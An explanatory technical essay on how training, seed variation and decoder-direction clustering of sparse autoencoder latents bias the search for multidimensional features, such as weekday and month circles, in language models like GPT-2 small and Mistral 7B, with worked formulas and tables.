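# How clustering sparse autoencoder latents biases the search for multidimensional features

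## What the search looks for and how it works

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, which each layer revises before the model predicts the next token. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. In GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019, an activation has 768 numbers, so we can picture it as a point in 768-dimensional space. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, want to know what such a point encodes.

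Most of them start from the idea that an activation is a sum of simpler parts, or features. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as the token being a weekday or the passage being legal prose. In the simplest version, the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has one direction in the space, and the activation lies further along that direction the more strongly the property holds. These directions are hard to find by looking at single neurons, because many neurons respond in several unrelated contexts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) work from the hypothesis of superposition, which is that a model can represent more features than it has neurons by giving them slightly overlapping directions, and that the overlap does little harm as long as few features are active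 at once.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on a model's activations to find those directions. Its first half, the encoder, reads an activation and assigns a strength to each of several thousand units, the latents. On any given token most latents stay silent, with a strength of exactly zero, and a few fire with a positive strength. The second half, the decoder, holds one vector for each latent, its decoder direction. It rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions of the latents that fired, each scaled by its strength:

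x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here x̂ is the reconstruction, b a constant offset, zⱼ the strength of latent j and dⱼ its decoder direction. The training loss has two main terms. One measures the distance between the reconstruction and the true activation, and the other penalizes the strengths, so that the SAE learns to rebuild each activation from few latents. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the strongest latents (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026, *SynthSAEBench*). Joseph Bloom trained a public set of twelve SAEs for GPT-2 small. According to the release page, *GPT2 Small SAEs*, each has about 25,000 latents, 32 for every dimension of the activation, and was trained on 300 million tokens.

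Some latents are easy to interpret. For example, Cunningham and colleagues found one that fires almost only on apostrophes, and removing its contribution reduced the model's prediction of a following "s" more than any other prediction. Much of the literature also calls such latents "features", which is harmless when each latent matches one property of the input. But a latent is only the SAE's approximation of a feature. It has a single direction and a single strength, so it suits a property that varies along a line. The days of the week form a cycle, with Sunday just after Saturday and just before Monday, so they fit on a line only if we cut the cycle somewhere.

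### Features that need more than one dimension

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025), Engels, Michaud and colleagues set out to define exactly when a feature needs several dimensions. They define a feature as a function that takes any input from the subset of inputs on which the feature is active and returns a list of d numbers. For instance, a function that returns the value of an integer token is a one-dimensional feature that is active only on integers.

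When d is two or more, two unrelated one-dimensional features could be combined and called a two-dimensional feature. The definition therefore depends on whether a feature is reducible. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits them into two groups, a and b, that meet at least one of two conditions.

Under the condition of separability, a and b are statistically independent, p(a, b) = p(a)p(b), so that knowledge of one is no help in guessing the other. The example in the paper is the latitude and longitude of place names. The two occur together all the time, yet on this definition they are two features that share their tokens. (The example is idealised. Towns crowd onto the continents, and a real list of places would show some dependence between the two coordinates.)

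The other condition makes the feature a mixture. On some share w of the tokens, b stays at zero and only a varies, while the remaining tokens lie elsewhere:

p(a, b) = w · p₁(a)δ(b) + (1 − w) · p₂(a, b), with 0 < w < 1

δ(b) puts all the probability at b = 0, and the two terms must not overlap. Engels and colleagues suggest dog breeds as an example. If a model represents each breed with its own direction and no token names two breeds at once, the activations spread over many dimensions, but they are made up of one-dimensional features, at most one of which is active on any token.

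A feature that meets neither condition under any rotation and shift is an irreducible multidimensional feature. The standard example is a circle with points all the way round. Its coordinates are never independent, however the axes are turned, because a point's horizontal position leaves at most two possible vertical positions. No straight line meets the circle in more than two points. Under the strict definition, though, weekdays would be reducible if the seven days were equally common and sat at the exact corners of a regular heptagon. A line through two corners would then hold two sevenths of the points, which is enough to make the feature a mixture.

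Real clouds seldom meet or break such conditions cleanly, and Engels and colleagues replace the yes-or-no verdict with two scores. The separability index rests on mutual information, a measure of how far knowledge of one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(a; b) = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a)p(b)) ]

Mutual information is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base two. Two separate tosses of a fair coin have zero bits of mutual information, while a toss and an exact record of it have one. For a cloud of points, the value depends on the direction of the axes. A uniformly filled square gives zero when the axes run along its sides and a positive number when they run along its diagonals. The separability index is the smallest value over all rotations, so the square counts as separable. A low index means that the cloud splits into independent parts. The mixture index is the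 largest share of the cloud that fits into one narrow band, and a high value suggests several lower-dimensional features. A promising candidate therefore has a high separability index and a low mixture index.

Both scores measure how points are distributed over a body of text, not how the model uses them. The same representation could look irreducible in one corpus and separable in another where its values occur in different proportions. Engels and colleagues considered a computational definition, based on whether a representation can be split into parts without changing the model's accuracy on a task. They didn't use it as the main definition because it requires a chosen set of prompts, and they wanted to search without a target in mind.

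### From latents to a cloud of points

No single latent can represent a circle, but Engels and colleagues argue that the SAE will still leave traces of one. Two latents could span the circle's plane, but both would have to fire to reconstruct it, which the sparsity penalty discourages. An SAE with latents to spare is more likely to place many of them in that plane, each pointing at a different part of the circle. Adding latents reduces the reconstruction error. Suppose the circle has radius one and is centered on the origin, and only one latent can fire at a time. With six evenly spaced directions, the error at a point halfway between two of them is 0.5, and with twelve it drops to about 0.26. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) prove a general version in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*. If the SAE may use fewer latents at once than the feature has dimensions,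 and the feature fills at least some patch of its space, the number of directions the SAE needs grows without limit as the permitted error shrinks.

Neighbouring latents on such a circle point in similar directions, so a method that clusters latents by direction should be able to group them together. Engels and colleagues first tried this on artificial data. When they trained an SAE with only two latents on points from one circle, both latents fired on every point. With ten latents, the directions spread out around the circle and only some of the latents fired on each point. The researchers then generated points in ten dimensions, half from a circle in one plane and half from a circle in a perpendicular plane, and trained an SAE with 64 latents. Clustering sorted the latents by plane, and each group reconstructed its circle almost perfectly. The test was easy because the two circles were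 equally common and the researchers set the algorithm to find two clusters.

The search follows the same stages on a language model. It starts with a trained SAE and computes the cosine similarity between the decoder directions of pairs of latents. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. A clustering algorithm then groups latents with similar decoder directions. The algorithm and its settings vary between models. Each cluster is a hypothesis that its latents are pieces of one feature.

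The next stage rebuilds activations from one cluster at a time. The researchers run a large body of text through the model and the SAE, and for each token they set every latent outside the cluster to zero. This leaves the sum of zⱼdⱼ over the latents j in the cluster. Tokens on which none of these latents fire are dropped, and the rest form a cloud with one point per token. This step is meant to remove the other features that share the activation, but it also makes the cloud depend on the clustering. For example, if a cluster contains latents that respond to weekdays but the latent for Thursday was placed in another cluster, that latent's contribution is lost and Thursday may be missing from the plot.

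A cluster of n latents produces a cloud with at most n dimensions, which is too many to look at when n is twenty. Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces the number by finding the direction along which the cloud spreads most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining spread, and so on. Projecting the cloud onto the plane defined by any two of these principal components gives a two-dimensional plot, which leaves out any variation outside that plane.

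Even when the search finds a ring, the choice of plane matters. In the clusters that Engels and colleagues show, the first component usually tracks how strongly the latents fire overall, and the ring appears in the second and third. They describe the whole object as more like a cone than a circle. A plot of only the two largest components would show the cone from the side.

In the last stage, researchers decide whether the cloud is an irreducible feature. They can compute the separability and mixture indices on two-dimensional projections of the cloud, or check the plots for a structure known to be irreducible, such as a circle. Engels and colleagues did both.

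Later researchers have kept this outline but changed some of its steps. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, group latents by co-activation (how often they fire on the same token) and argue that the angle between decoder directions is a poor guide to which latents belong together. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, clusters by decoder direction in Google's Gemma-2-9B but tests each cloud for a simplex, a shape such as a triangle or tetrahedron. A model could represent a few hidden states as the corners of a simplex and its uncertainty among them as the points in between.

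### The circles it found

The search found three circles in GPT-2 small. One contains the days of the week and another the months of the year, both in calendar order, and the third contains the years of the twentieth century. Engels and colleagues also trained their own SAEs, with 65,536 latents each, on Mistral 7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, and again found circles for days and months. The Mistral circles include some related terms in sensible positions. "Weekend" falls between Saturday and Sunday, and the seasons fall among the months, with "winter" between December and January. Intervening on the weekday and month circles changed Mistral's answers to calendar arithmetic, which suggests that the model uses them for this task.

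The list is short for a method that began with tens of thousands of latents in each model. In Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues inspected many clusters but found nothing else that was both plainly interesting and clearly irreducible. The circles come from clustering one layer in each model, layer 7 of 12 in GPT-2 and layer 8 of 32 in Mistral, which could not reveal features that exist only in later layers. This may partly explain why the list is short.

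Engels and colleagues list four other possibilities and do not choose between them. They may have failed to interpret some clusters that scored well. Most multidimensional features may have more than two dimensions. The clustering may be too weak to assemble some features, or the models may contain few of them. The first three would be faults of the search and only the last a fact about language models, but each could produce the same short list of circles.

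### Misses, false finds and the missing answer key

A false negative is a real multidimensional feature that the search misses. This can happen at any stage. The SAE may have too few latents for the feature, the clustering may split those latents among several groups, the indices may rank the right cluster low, or a person may overlook the right plot. A false positive is a cluster that the search accepts but that does not represent a single multidimensional feature. For example, latents for separate but related words could end up in one cluster, and their points could form a pattern that someone mistakes for a single feature.

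Measuring how often either error occurs would require a complete list of the model's features. Nobody knows a language model's true features, as Chanin (2026) points out in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, so researchers judge SAEs by proxies, such as how well a few latents predict a text's topic or language. These proxies have problems too, and at one common setting, two that Chanin audited gave an SAE lower scores the longer it trained. They also evaluate the SAE as a whole, so they are little help in determining whether a particular group of latents forms one feature.

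Artificial data avoid this problem because their features are known. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a benchmark with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, but each feature is a single direction by design, so the benchmark cannot test whether a search finds multidimensional features. Bhalla and colleagues built more suitable test data by placing 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres, tori and helices, in a 128-dimensional space. They could then check which groups of latents recovered the shapes. How far such results apply to a real model depends on how closely its unknown features resemble the artificial ones.

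For real models, there are partial lists of known shapes. Bhalla and colleagues wrote template sentences about ages, temperatures, colours and days, varied one word at a time, and found curved shapes in the activations of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. If the search does not return a shape that the model is known to have, that is a false negative. These lists cannot give the rate of false negatives, because they contain only properties that someone thought to write templates for. The rate of false positives is somewhat easier to estimate, since one can examine the accepted clusters one by one or run the same tests on groups that ought to fail. Levinson tested random groups of latents, and three of them passed the geometric screening that thirteen real clusters had passed, so a convincing shape alone is weak evidence that a cluster is a feature.

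The search probably misses some kinds of features more than others. Because it scores and plots two dimensions at a time, it tends to find features with few dimensions. It also tends to find features that are active often, because the argument for clustering, as Engels and colleagues state it, assumes that the SAE is large enough and the feature active often enough for the SAE to learn to reconstruct it. Finally, the search favours recognisable shapes because a person reads the plots, and a ring of weekdays in calendar order is much easier to identify than a curved surface in four dimensions whose axes have no names.

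## How the autoencoder decides which features get enough latents to be found

Training determines how many latents each feature gets before the clustering algorithm groups them, so a circular feature with only one or two latents cannot appear as a ring in any later plot. This is why Engels and colleagues make their argument conditional on a large enough SAE and an active enough feature. They do not quantify either condition, and the two depend on each other, since a feature that is too rare for a small SAE may be common enough for a larger one.

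Their toy circle shows how much the number of latents matters. The SAE with only two latents needed both of them and the constant offset for every point. A latent's strength is never negative, so two directions alone reach only the wedge between them. The offset moved the corner of the wedge so that the whole circle lay inside it. This works for a single circle that is always present. An SAE trained on a language model has one offset for thousands of features that come and go, so that offset cannot suit each of them, and the SAE needs latents on every side of a circle.

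### Latents as a budget

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as the division of a fixed budget of latents. "Feature manifold" is their name for a multidimensional feature, typically one whose values lie on a curve or surface. They assume that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. The average loss then splits into one term per feature:

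loss = p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …, with n₁ + n₂ + … = N

Here pᵢ is the firing rate of feature i, nᵢ the number of latents it receives, Lᵢ(nᵢ) the loss that remains on tokens where the feature is active, and N the size of the dictionary. The best SAE divides its latents among the features to make the sum as small as possible. Real features overlap, and a latent can serve several of them, so the formula describes only the main pressure on training.

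When features are either present or absent, one latent removes all of a feature's reconstruction error and a second can't reduce it further, so an SAE with N latents learns the N most frequent features. Michaud and colleagues note that this fits an earlier finding that Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet learned concepts roughly in order of how often they occur in text.

A circle is different because each added latent removes only part of the error. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs of increasing size on points from a circle, the loss kept falling slightly as the latents divided the circle into finer pieces, levelling off only after dozens of latents. The SAE could have used each latent beyond the first few for a feature it has not yet learned.

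### A worked example

As an illustration, take a circle of radius one with points spaced evenly around it, and let one latent fire at a time with whatever strength fits best. A point at angle φ from the nearest decoder direction leaves a squared error of sin²φ. With n evenly spaced directions, the average over the circle is

E(n) = 1/2 − (n/4π) sin(2π/n)

This error is about 0.18 with four latents and 0.05 with eight. The four extra latents together reduce the error by about 0.13 each time the circle is active, or 0.033 per latent. The SAE could instead use a latent for a one-dimensional feature of strength one, which would reduce the error by 1 each time that feature is active. The better choice depends on how often each feature occurs. Suppose one circle is active on 1 token in 1,000, another on 1 in 1,000,000, and the one-dimensional feature on 1 in 100,000.

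| Use of the latents | Saving per latent each time the feature is active | Times active per million tokens | Saving per latent per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent circle, from four latents to eight | 0.033 | 1,000 | 33 |
| One-dimensional feature, its only latent | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Rare circle, its first four latents | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Rare circle, from four latents to eight | 0.033 | 1 | 0.033 |

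Extra latents on the frequent circle save about three times as much as a latent for the one-dimensional feature. On the rare circle, even the first four save only a fiftieth as much. As long as the SAE has one-dimensional features of this frequency left to learn, the best division gives the rare circle no latents and the frequent circle nine. A tenth latent on the frequent circle would save about 7 per million tokens, less than the 10 saved by a latent for another one-dimensional feature.

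By the same arithmetic, an eighth latent on a circle is worthwhile only if the circle is active roughly 70 times as often as the rarest one-dimensional feature the SAE learns. For a fourth latent, the ratio is about nine. The SAE represents circles between these two limits, but coarsely. If one latent fires at a time, the SAE reconstructs a circle with four latents as four spokes. Half of the points then lie on a single line, so the mixture index would count against the feature even though it is a circle.

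Features of higher dimension need even more latents. Suppose the points cover the surface of a sphere, again with one latent firing at a time. Even if the latents could divide the surface into equal round caps, the SAE would need 40 latents to match the error that eight achieve on a circle. If a circle and a sphere are equally common, the SAE is more likely to cover the sphere coarsely.

The example leaves out the sparsity penalty, which would slightly favour the frequent circle. One latent fires on each of the circle's tokens whether the circle has four latents or eight, but a latent for a new feature adds a penalty wherever that feature occurs. The example also gives all the features the same size. Squared error grows with the square of the radius, so a circle of radius three would count nine times as much as one of radius one. A rare feature with large activations could therefore get more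 latents than an equally rare one with small activations.

### Wider dictionaries

A wider dictionary lets the SAE learn rarer features, but some of the added latents go to features it has already learned. To work out the split, Michaud and colleagues assume that the i-th most common feature has a firing rate p proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss on each feature falls as n^−β when it receives n latents. A large α means that firing rates drop quickly from common to rare features, and a small β means that extra latents reduce the loss only slowly. The best split gives each feature a number of latents proportional to p^(1/(1+β)).

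On the circle in the worked example, the error falls roughly as 1/n², so β is about 2. If all features behaved this way, a feature a thousand times rarer than another would get about a tenth as many latents. A smaller β widens the gap. Michaud and colleagues measured a β of roughly 0.05 on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, where the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. With that β, the rarer feature would get about 1/720 as many.

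When β is larger than α, the number of features that the SAE discovers grows in proportion to its width. When β is smaller, most of the added latents go to the common multidimensional features, and the share that finds anything new shrinks towards zero. In one simulation, only the most frequent feature was a manifold, and all the others were either present or absent. An SAE with 100 million latents discovered about 3 million features, so about 97 million latents went to the manifold. Clustering such an SAE would produce little besides one enormous group of latents for that manifold.

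Michaud and colleagues do not claim that real SAEs behave like this. To estimate α, they ranked the latents of two SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection for its Gemma 2 models, by how often they fire. The firing rate fell with rank at slopes of −0.74 and −0.57, which they interpreted as an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But under their own formula the slope is −(1 + α), so these values would make α negative, outside the range their model covers. The estimate is also weak because several latents may share one feature, and their firing rates then differ from the feature's.

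They consider another result the strongest argument against runaway tiling. When they varied the toy points' distance from the centre between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension. The SAE had apparently learned a pair of opposite directions for each axis, or four latents for a circle. Varying the distance is also more realistic, since the circles in GPT-2 turned out to be cones. In Gemma Scope, Michaud and colleagues found few latents with a near-identical neighbour, whereas heavy tiling of a small shape should produce many.

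If real SAEs do settle on pairs of opposite directions, new latents no longer all go to frequent features, but this helps the search little. Four latents along two perpendicular axes have no neighbours that point in similar directions, so a method that groups latents by angle has no basis for grouping them. Yet the method did find the weekday circle, even though that circle varies in strength. One possible reason is that weekday tokens bunch around seven points, so a latent for each day can reconstruct them with little error. A continuous feature has no such points, so the search may work best for cyclic features that take a few common values.

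### Capture, tiling and dilution

The same number of latents can divide a feature in different ways, and Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three. In subspace capture, a small fixed set of latents spans the feature's whole space and fires together on all its values. The set may contain no more latents than the feature's embedding dimension, the number of dimensions its shape takes up. A circle has an embedding dimension of two, although one angle is enough to locate a point on it. In tiling, different latents cover different regions, so moving along the shape switches one latent off and the next one on. (Bhalla and colleagues call this clean form "shattering" and use "tiling" more broadly.) Dilution is intermediate: several partly redundant latents fire at each point, and the active group changes gradually from one region to the next.

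They prove that a feature is captured if the reconstruction error is low, the dictionary contains a set of latents that spans the feature, and no two decoder directions overlap too much. For a circle, the cosine between any two directions in the dictionary must stay below 1/3 in absolute value. A dictionary that tiles even one feature finely breaks this condition. The proof also assumes an idealised encoder that picks latents one by one to fit each point, whereas a trained SAE computes all its latent activations in a single step.

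Bhalla and colleagues tested which arrangement SAEs learn by training them on their artificial data, which has 48 shapes, six variants each of eight types. Each example was the sum of a few randomly chosen shapes, and the SAEs had 512 latents, nearly eleven per shape. All shapes were equally common. The researchers also rescaled them to the same average size, because otherwise the SAE would have used most of its latents on the large shapes and treated the small ones as noise. With frequency and size equalized, the test shows only how an SAE divides latents among features that matter equally to its loss.

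They measured how well the autoencoder captured each shape separately. They kept the few latents whose decoder directions accounted for most of the shape's variation, set the others to zero, and computed the fraction of the shape's variance that the reconstruction still explained. A fraction near 1 with as many latents as the shape has embedding dimensions indicates that the autoencoder captured the shape.

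The result depended on k, the number of latents that fire on each example, which ranged from 3 to 25. When k was very low, unrelated shapes shared latents, and when it was high, many redundant latents fired on every point. The score peaked near k = 4, but most shapes cannot have been fully captured at that setting. Each evaluation example contained four shapes, so four firing latents leave one per shape on average, and a circle needs at least two. Groups of latents that fired together matched the true shapes most cleanly when k was between about 8 and 16. The best k therefore depends on how many features are active at once and how many dimensions they have, and nobody knows either number for a language model.

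Bhalla and colleagues applied the same measurement to the curved shapes they had found in Llama-3.1-8B with template sentences. They trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. As they let more latents contribute, the explained variance rose, and it levelled off only when the number of latents was well above each shape's embedding dimension. Some excess is unavoidable, because a latent's strength cannot be negative and even a tidy solution may need two opposite latents per dimension. In dilution, however, the number of latents is often about ten times the embedding dimension, and they conclude that current SAEs are in the dilution regime.

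With the years in their templates, for example, most of the SAEs had some latents that tracked the last digit, firing on every tenth year, and others that carried information about the decade. A latent for years ending in 7 responds at points all along the curve, so these latents do not form the simple chain of neighbours that tiling would produce. Together, the latents may still reconstruct the whole curve, but only if the search puts both kinds in the same cluster. Most of the template properties are everyday ones, so the results show how SAEs divide up familiar features but provide little evidence about rare ones.

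### Another training run gives different latents

Chance also affects which latents an SAE ends up with, because training starts from random values. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared SAEs that differed only in the random seed used to generate these values. They paired each latent in one SAE with a counterpart in another and counted it as shared if the encoder and the decoder gave the same pairing and the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in both. Two SAEs with about 32,000 latents on Pythia 160M, a small open model, shared 42% of their latents. Two with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one SAE had no match in the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret, so a single run probably misses features that another would find.

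A wider SAE does not solve this problem. Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap between runs fell as they added latents or let more of them fire at once, although it rose with longer training. Overlap was also lower for SAEs that keep only a fixed number of the strongest latents than for older designs with a sparsity penalty, which are closer to the ones that Engels and colleagues clustered.

Firing frequency explains part of the disagreement between the SAEs. The latents that fired most often appeared in all nine SAEs, and those that fired least often appeared in only one. The pattern did not hold between these extremes, where many unmatched latents fired more often than shared ones.

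Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer an explanation for the stable part. They prove that if every feature is a single direction and the SAE is suitably sparse, larger SAEs recover more of the features, starting with the most common in the training data. In their tests on two models that turn whole texts into vectors, about 70% of the latents in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their latents, as the theory predicts for features common to both. The theory does not cover multidimensional features, so it supports selection by frequency only for the one-dimensional features that compete with them, but it suggests that the choice of training text influences what the search can find.

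Multidimensional features may cause some of the instability. Paulo and Belrose suggest that SAEs trained with different seeds may break such a feature into different directions. Engels and colleagues point out that no choice of directions on the toy circle is more natural than another. Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs agreed only weakly in their decoder directions but strongly in how they encoded points on one known shape. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) describes related work by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction and concentrate in low-dimensional subspaces that do recur from run to run.

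However, circles alone are unlikely to explain much of it. Suppose two SAEs cover the same circle with equal numbers of evenly spaced latents, but one set is rotated relative to the other. With four or more latents, each decoder direction is still within 45 degrees of its nearest counterpart, so their cosine is at least 0.707, above the 0.7 threshold. The angle can be larger in three dimensions. If each SAE uses six latents, one in each direction along three perpendicular axes, a rotation can leave a latent about 55 degrees from its nearest counterpart, with a cosine of only 0.58. To the extent that unmatched latents come from multidimensional features, they are more likely to belong to features with three or more dimensions, which the search is poorly equipped to recognise.

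The amount of training data also matters. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one design, 2% of latents closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% did after 50 million, even though reconstruction was already close to the reference. Low reconstruction error therefore doesn't show that the latents have settled. Latents for rare features have the least chance to settle because training includes so few examples of them. The GPT-2 SAEs were trained on 300 million tokens, which contain only about 300 examples of a feature that is active on one token in a million.

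Engels and colleagues found their circles in one SAE per model. The agreement between SAEs on known shapes suggests that searching an SAE trained with another seed would find the weekday circle again. A rarer feature, or one with more dimensions, could have enough latents to be found in one training run and too few in the next, so its absence from a single SAE is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

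## Grouping latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions

Once the SAE is trained, Engels and colleagues group its latents by decoder direction to find which ones belong together. They expect each multidimensional feature to have its own small subspace, nearly perpendicular to those of other features. Latents for the same feature should then point in similar directions, while latents for different features should be nearly perpendicular. The simplest version of the method links every pair of latents whose cosine similarity exceeds a threshold and takes each connected group as a cluster. If a feature has enough latents, they expect one of the clusters to match it exactly.

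Grouping latents by cosine similarity only works if latents for the same feature are close enough to link and latents for different features are far enough apart to stay separate. Either condition can fail, and changing a setting to fix one tends to make the other worse.

### Two clustering algorithms

For GPT-2, Engels and colleagues used spectral clustering on the roughly 25,000 latents of layer 7. Spectral clustering starts from a table of the similarity between every pair of latents. It computes new coordinates for each latent from the main patterns in this table (its eigenvectors, after some rescaling), so that latents with strong links, directly or through other latents, lie close together. It then sorts the latents into a number of clusters that the researcher chooses in advance. Engels and colleagues chose 1,000, which gives an average of about 25 latents per cluster.

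The table held angular similarities. Angular similarity is usually defined as one minus the angle divided by 180 degrees, so two latents that point the same way score 1, perpendicular latents score 0.5 and opposite latents score 0.

The same algorithm passed the toy test with two circles in perpendicular planes. The chain of close neighbours around each circle kept its latents in one group, even though a latent is less similar to the one opposite it on its own circle than to any latent on the other circle. If the two circles shared the 64 latents equally, neighbours were only about 11 degrees apart, and no latent had a close neighbour in the other plane.

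A language model's SAE is much harder to cluster. In the toy test, the researchers knew how many circles to look for. If they had asked for four clusters, spectral clustering would probably have cut the circles into arcs. Nobody knows the right number of clusters for GPT-2, and Engels and colleagues report a sensitivity test only for Mistral.

Mistral's SAE has 65,536 latents, so a full table of similarities would have more than four billion entries, about seven times as many as for GPT-2. The researchers found spectral clustering difficult to run at that size and wrote a simpler algorithm:

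1. Link each latent to the two others with which it has the highest cosine similarity.
2. Treat every link as running both ways. A latent can therefore have more than two links, if it is among the nearest neighbours of several others.
3. Remove all links with a cosine below 0.5, which means an angle of more than 60 degrees.
4. Return each connected group as a cluster.

This produced about 2,700 clusters, with between 2 and 1,000 latents each. Unlike spectral clustering, which assigns every latent to a cluster, this method assigns no cluster to a latent that loses all its links in the third step, so the rest of the search excludes that latent.

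Engels and colleagues tested how much the settings matter by varying both the threshold and the number of neighbours. At each setting, they looked for the cluster with the highest Jaccard similarity to their weekday cluster. Jaccard similarity is the number of latents two clusters share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The number of neighbours made little difference, but a low threshold merged all the latents into one cluster and a high threshold left every latent alone. The weekday cluster appeared in a reasonably stable range between these extremes.

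So the weekday cluster does not depend on a lucky choice of 0.5. However, this tests only one cluster, which the researchers had already found at 0.5. The range that works for another feature depends on how many latents it has and how they are arranged, and may not include 0.5.

### What a threshold of 0.5 misses

If n latents are spaced evenly around a flat circle centred on the origin, neighbours are 360°/n apart and have a cosine similarity of cos(360°/n). With seven latents this is 0.62, and the circle forms one cluster. With five it is 0.31, so the algorithm removes every link and the search misses the circle. With six it is 0.5, which is exactly the threshold.

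An unevenly spaced ring of latents still forms a single cluster if no more than one gap between neighbors is wider than 60 degrees. One such gap leaves the latents connected in a chain, while two split them into separate clusters.

Under the assumptions of the worked example in the previous section, a circle gets four or five latents if it is active between about 9 and 28 times as often as the rarest one-dimensional feature the SAE learns. It gets a seventh only at about 45 times. The Mistral search would miss circles with four or five latents, even though the SAE represents them. Spectral clustering has no cutoff and may do better here, because neighbours in a ring of five have an angular similarity of 0.6, slightly higher than the 0.5 or so for unrelated latents.

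Neither algorithm can find a feature that the SAE represents with perpendicular latents, because unrelated latents are also nearly perpendicular. Lowering the threshold to 0 would link the feature's latents, but it would also link about half of all the other pairs in the dictionary.

Bhalla and colleagues prove that a feature with k embedding dimensions is captured when every cosine in the dictionary is below 1/(2k − 1) in absolute value. This limit is 1/3 for a circle and 1/5 in three dimensions. A dictionary that meets this condition contains no pair with a cosine of 0.5 or more, so the Mistral algorithm would return no clusters.

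#### Why cones are easier to find

The published circles are really cones, and all the latents of a cone share its "intensity" component, which raises the cosine between every pair. Suppose a share s of each decoder direction's squared length lies along the common axis, and the rest points outward around the circle. The cosine between neighbours is then

s + (1 − s) cos(360°/n)

The table gives the result for a flat circle and for two cones.

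| Latents around the circle | Flat circle (s = 0) | Cone with s = 0.3 | Cone with s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

With s = 0.3, five latents are enough to form a cluster, and with s = 0.5, four just reach the threshold. When s is at least 0.75, even latents on opposite sides of the cone are similar enough to be linked.

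The published examples are poor evidence about how many flat circles a model contains, because the clustering favours cones. Cones may also be common in models, since a model that marks a token as a weekday plausibly adds something that all seven days share.

#### Features with more dimensions

Suppose that a feature's values point in every direction within a k-dimensional subspace, and that the SAE has enough latents for every such direction to lie within 30 degrees of one of them. If we link every pair of latents with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, these latents must form a connected group. This is because round caps of radius 30 degrees around the latents cover the whole sphere of directions, and two caps that touch have centres at most 60 degrees apart, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of at least 0.5.

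Each cap covers at most a fraction ½ sin(30°)^(k−1) of the sphere, so the number of latents is at least

2 / sin(30°)^(k−1) = 2^k

For k = 10 this gives a lower bound of 1,024 latents. Using the exact area of the caps raises the bound to about 3,500, or one in seven of the latents in the GPT-2 SAE. An SAE is unlikely to use that many latents for one feature unless the feature is very common.

Covering the sphere is sufficient for linking the latents but not necessary. Two random directions in ten dimensions have about a 6% chance of lying within 60 degrees of each other, which is a cosine similarity of at least 0.5. If every such pair were linked, a hundred randomly placed latents would usually form a connected group. A threshold of 0.5 is therefore less of an obstacle to high-dimensional features than the covering figure suggests.

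The limit of two neighbours is probably a larger obstacle, because the Mistral algorithm does not link every qualifying pair. On an evenly covered ring, a latent's two nearest neighbours lie on either side of it, so two links from each latent are enough to connect the ring. On a surface, a latent has neighbours in many directions, but the algorithm adds links from it to only two of them. The group can then split into separate patches even where the latents are dense.

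Redundant latents can break up a ring in the same way. Suppose an SAE had three nearly identical latents for each day of the week. The two nearest neighbours of each latent would be the other two for the same day, so the algorithm would return seven clusters of three and no ring. Bhalla and colleagues found that current SAEs do spread features over many partly redundant latents. The day-of-the-week latents in Mistral evidently don't have this problem, since changing the number of neighbours changed their cluster little. But the sensitivity test covered only that feature, and two neighbours are most likely to be enough for a ring.

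The argument that different clusters occupy separate subspaces also has a gap. Engels and colleagues reason that latents from different clusters all have cosines below the threshold, so the spaces the clusters span must be nearly perpendicular. This is reasonable for a low threshold but not for 0.5. Suppose a latent has a cosine of 0.49 with each of three perpendicular latents in another cluster. Every pair is below the threshold, but the latent has a cosine of 0.85 with the closest direction in the space that the three span, so most of it lies inside that space. When each latent is linked to only two neighbours, even single pairs from different clusters can exceed 0.5. A feature can therefore extend beyond one cluster, and if a cluster looks incomplete, the missing latents may be in other clusters.

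### Clusters that join unrelated latents

The opposite error is to put latents for different features in the same cluster. This leads to a false positive if the combined cloud of points looks like a single multidimensional feature, and to a false negative if the extra latents hide a real one.

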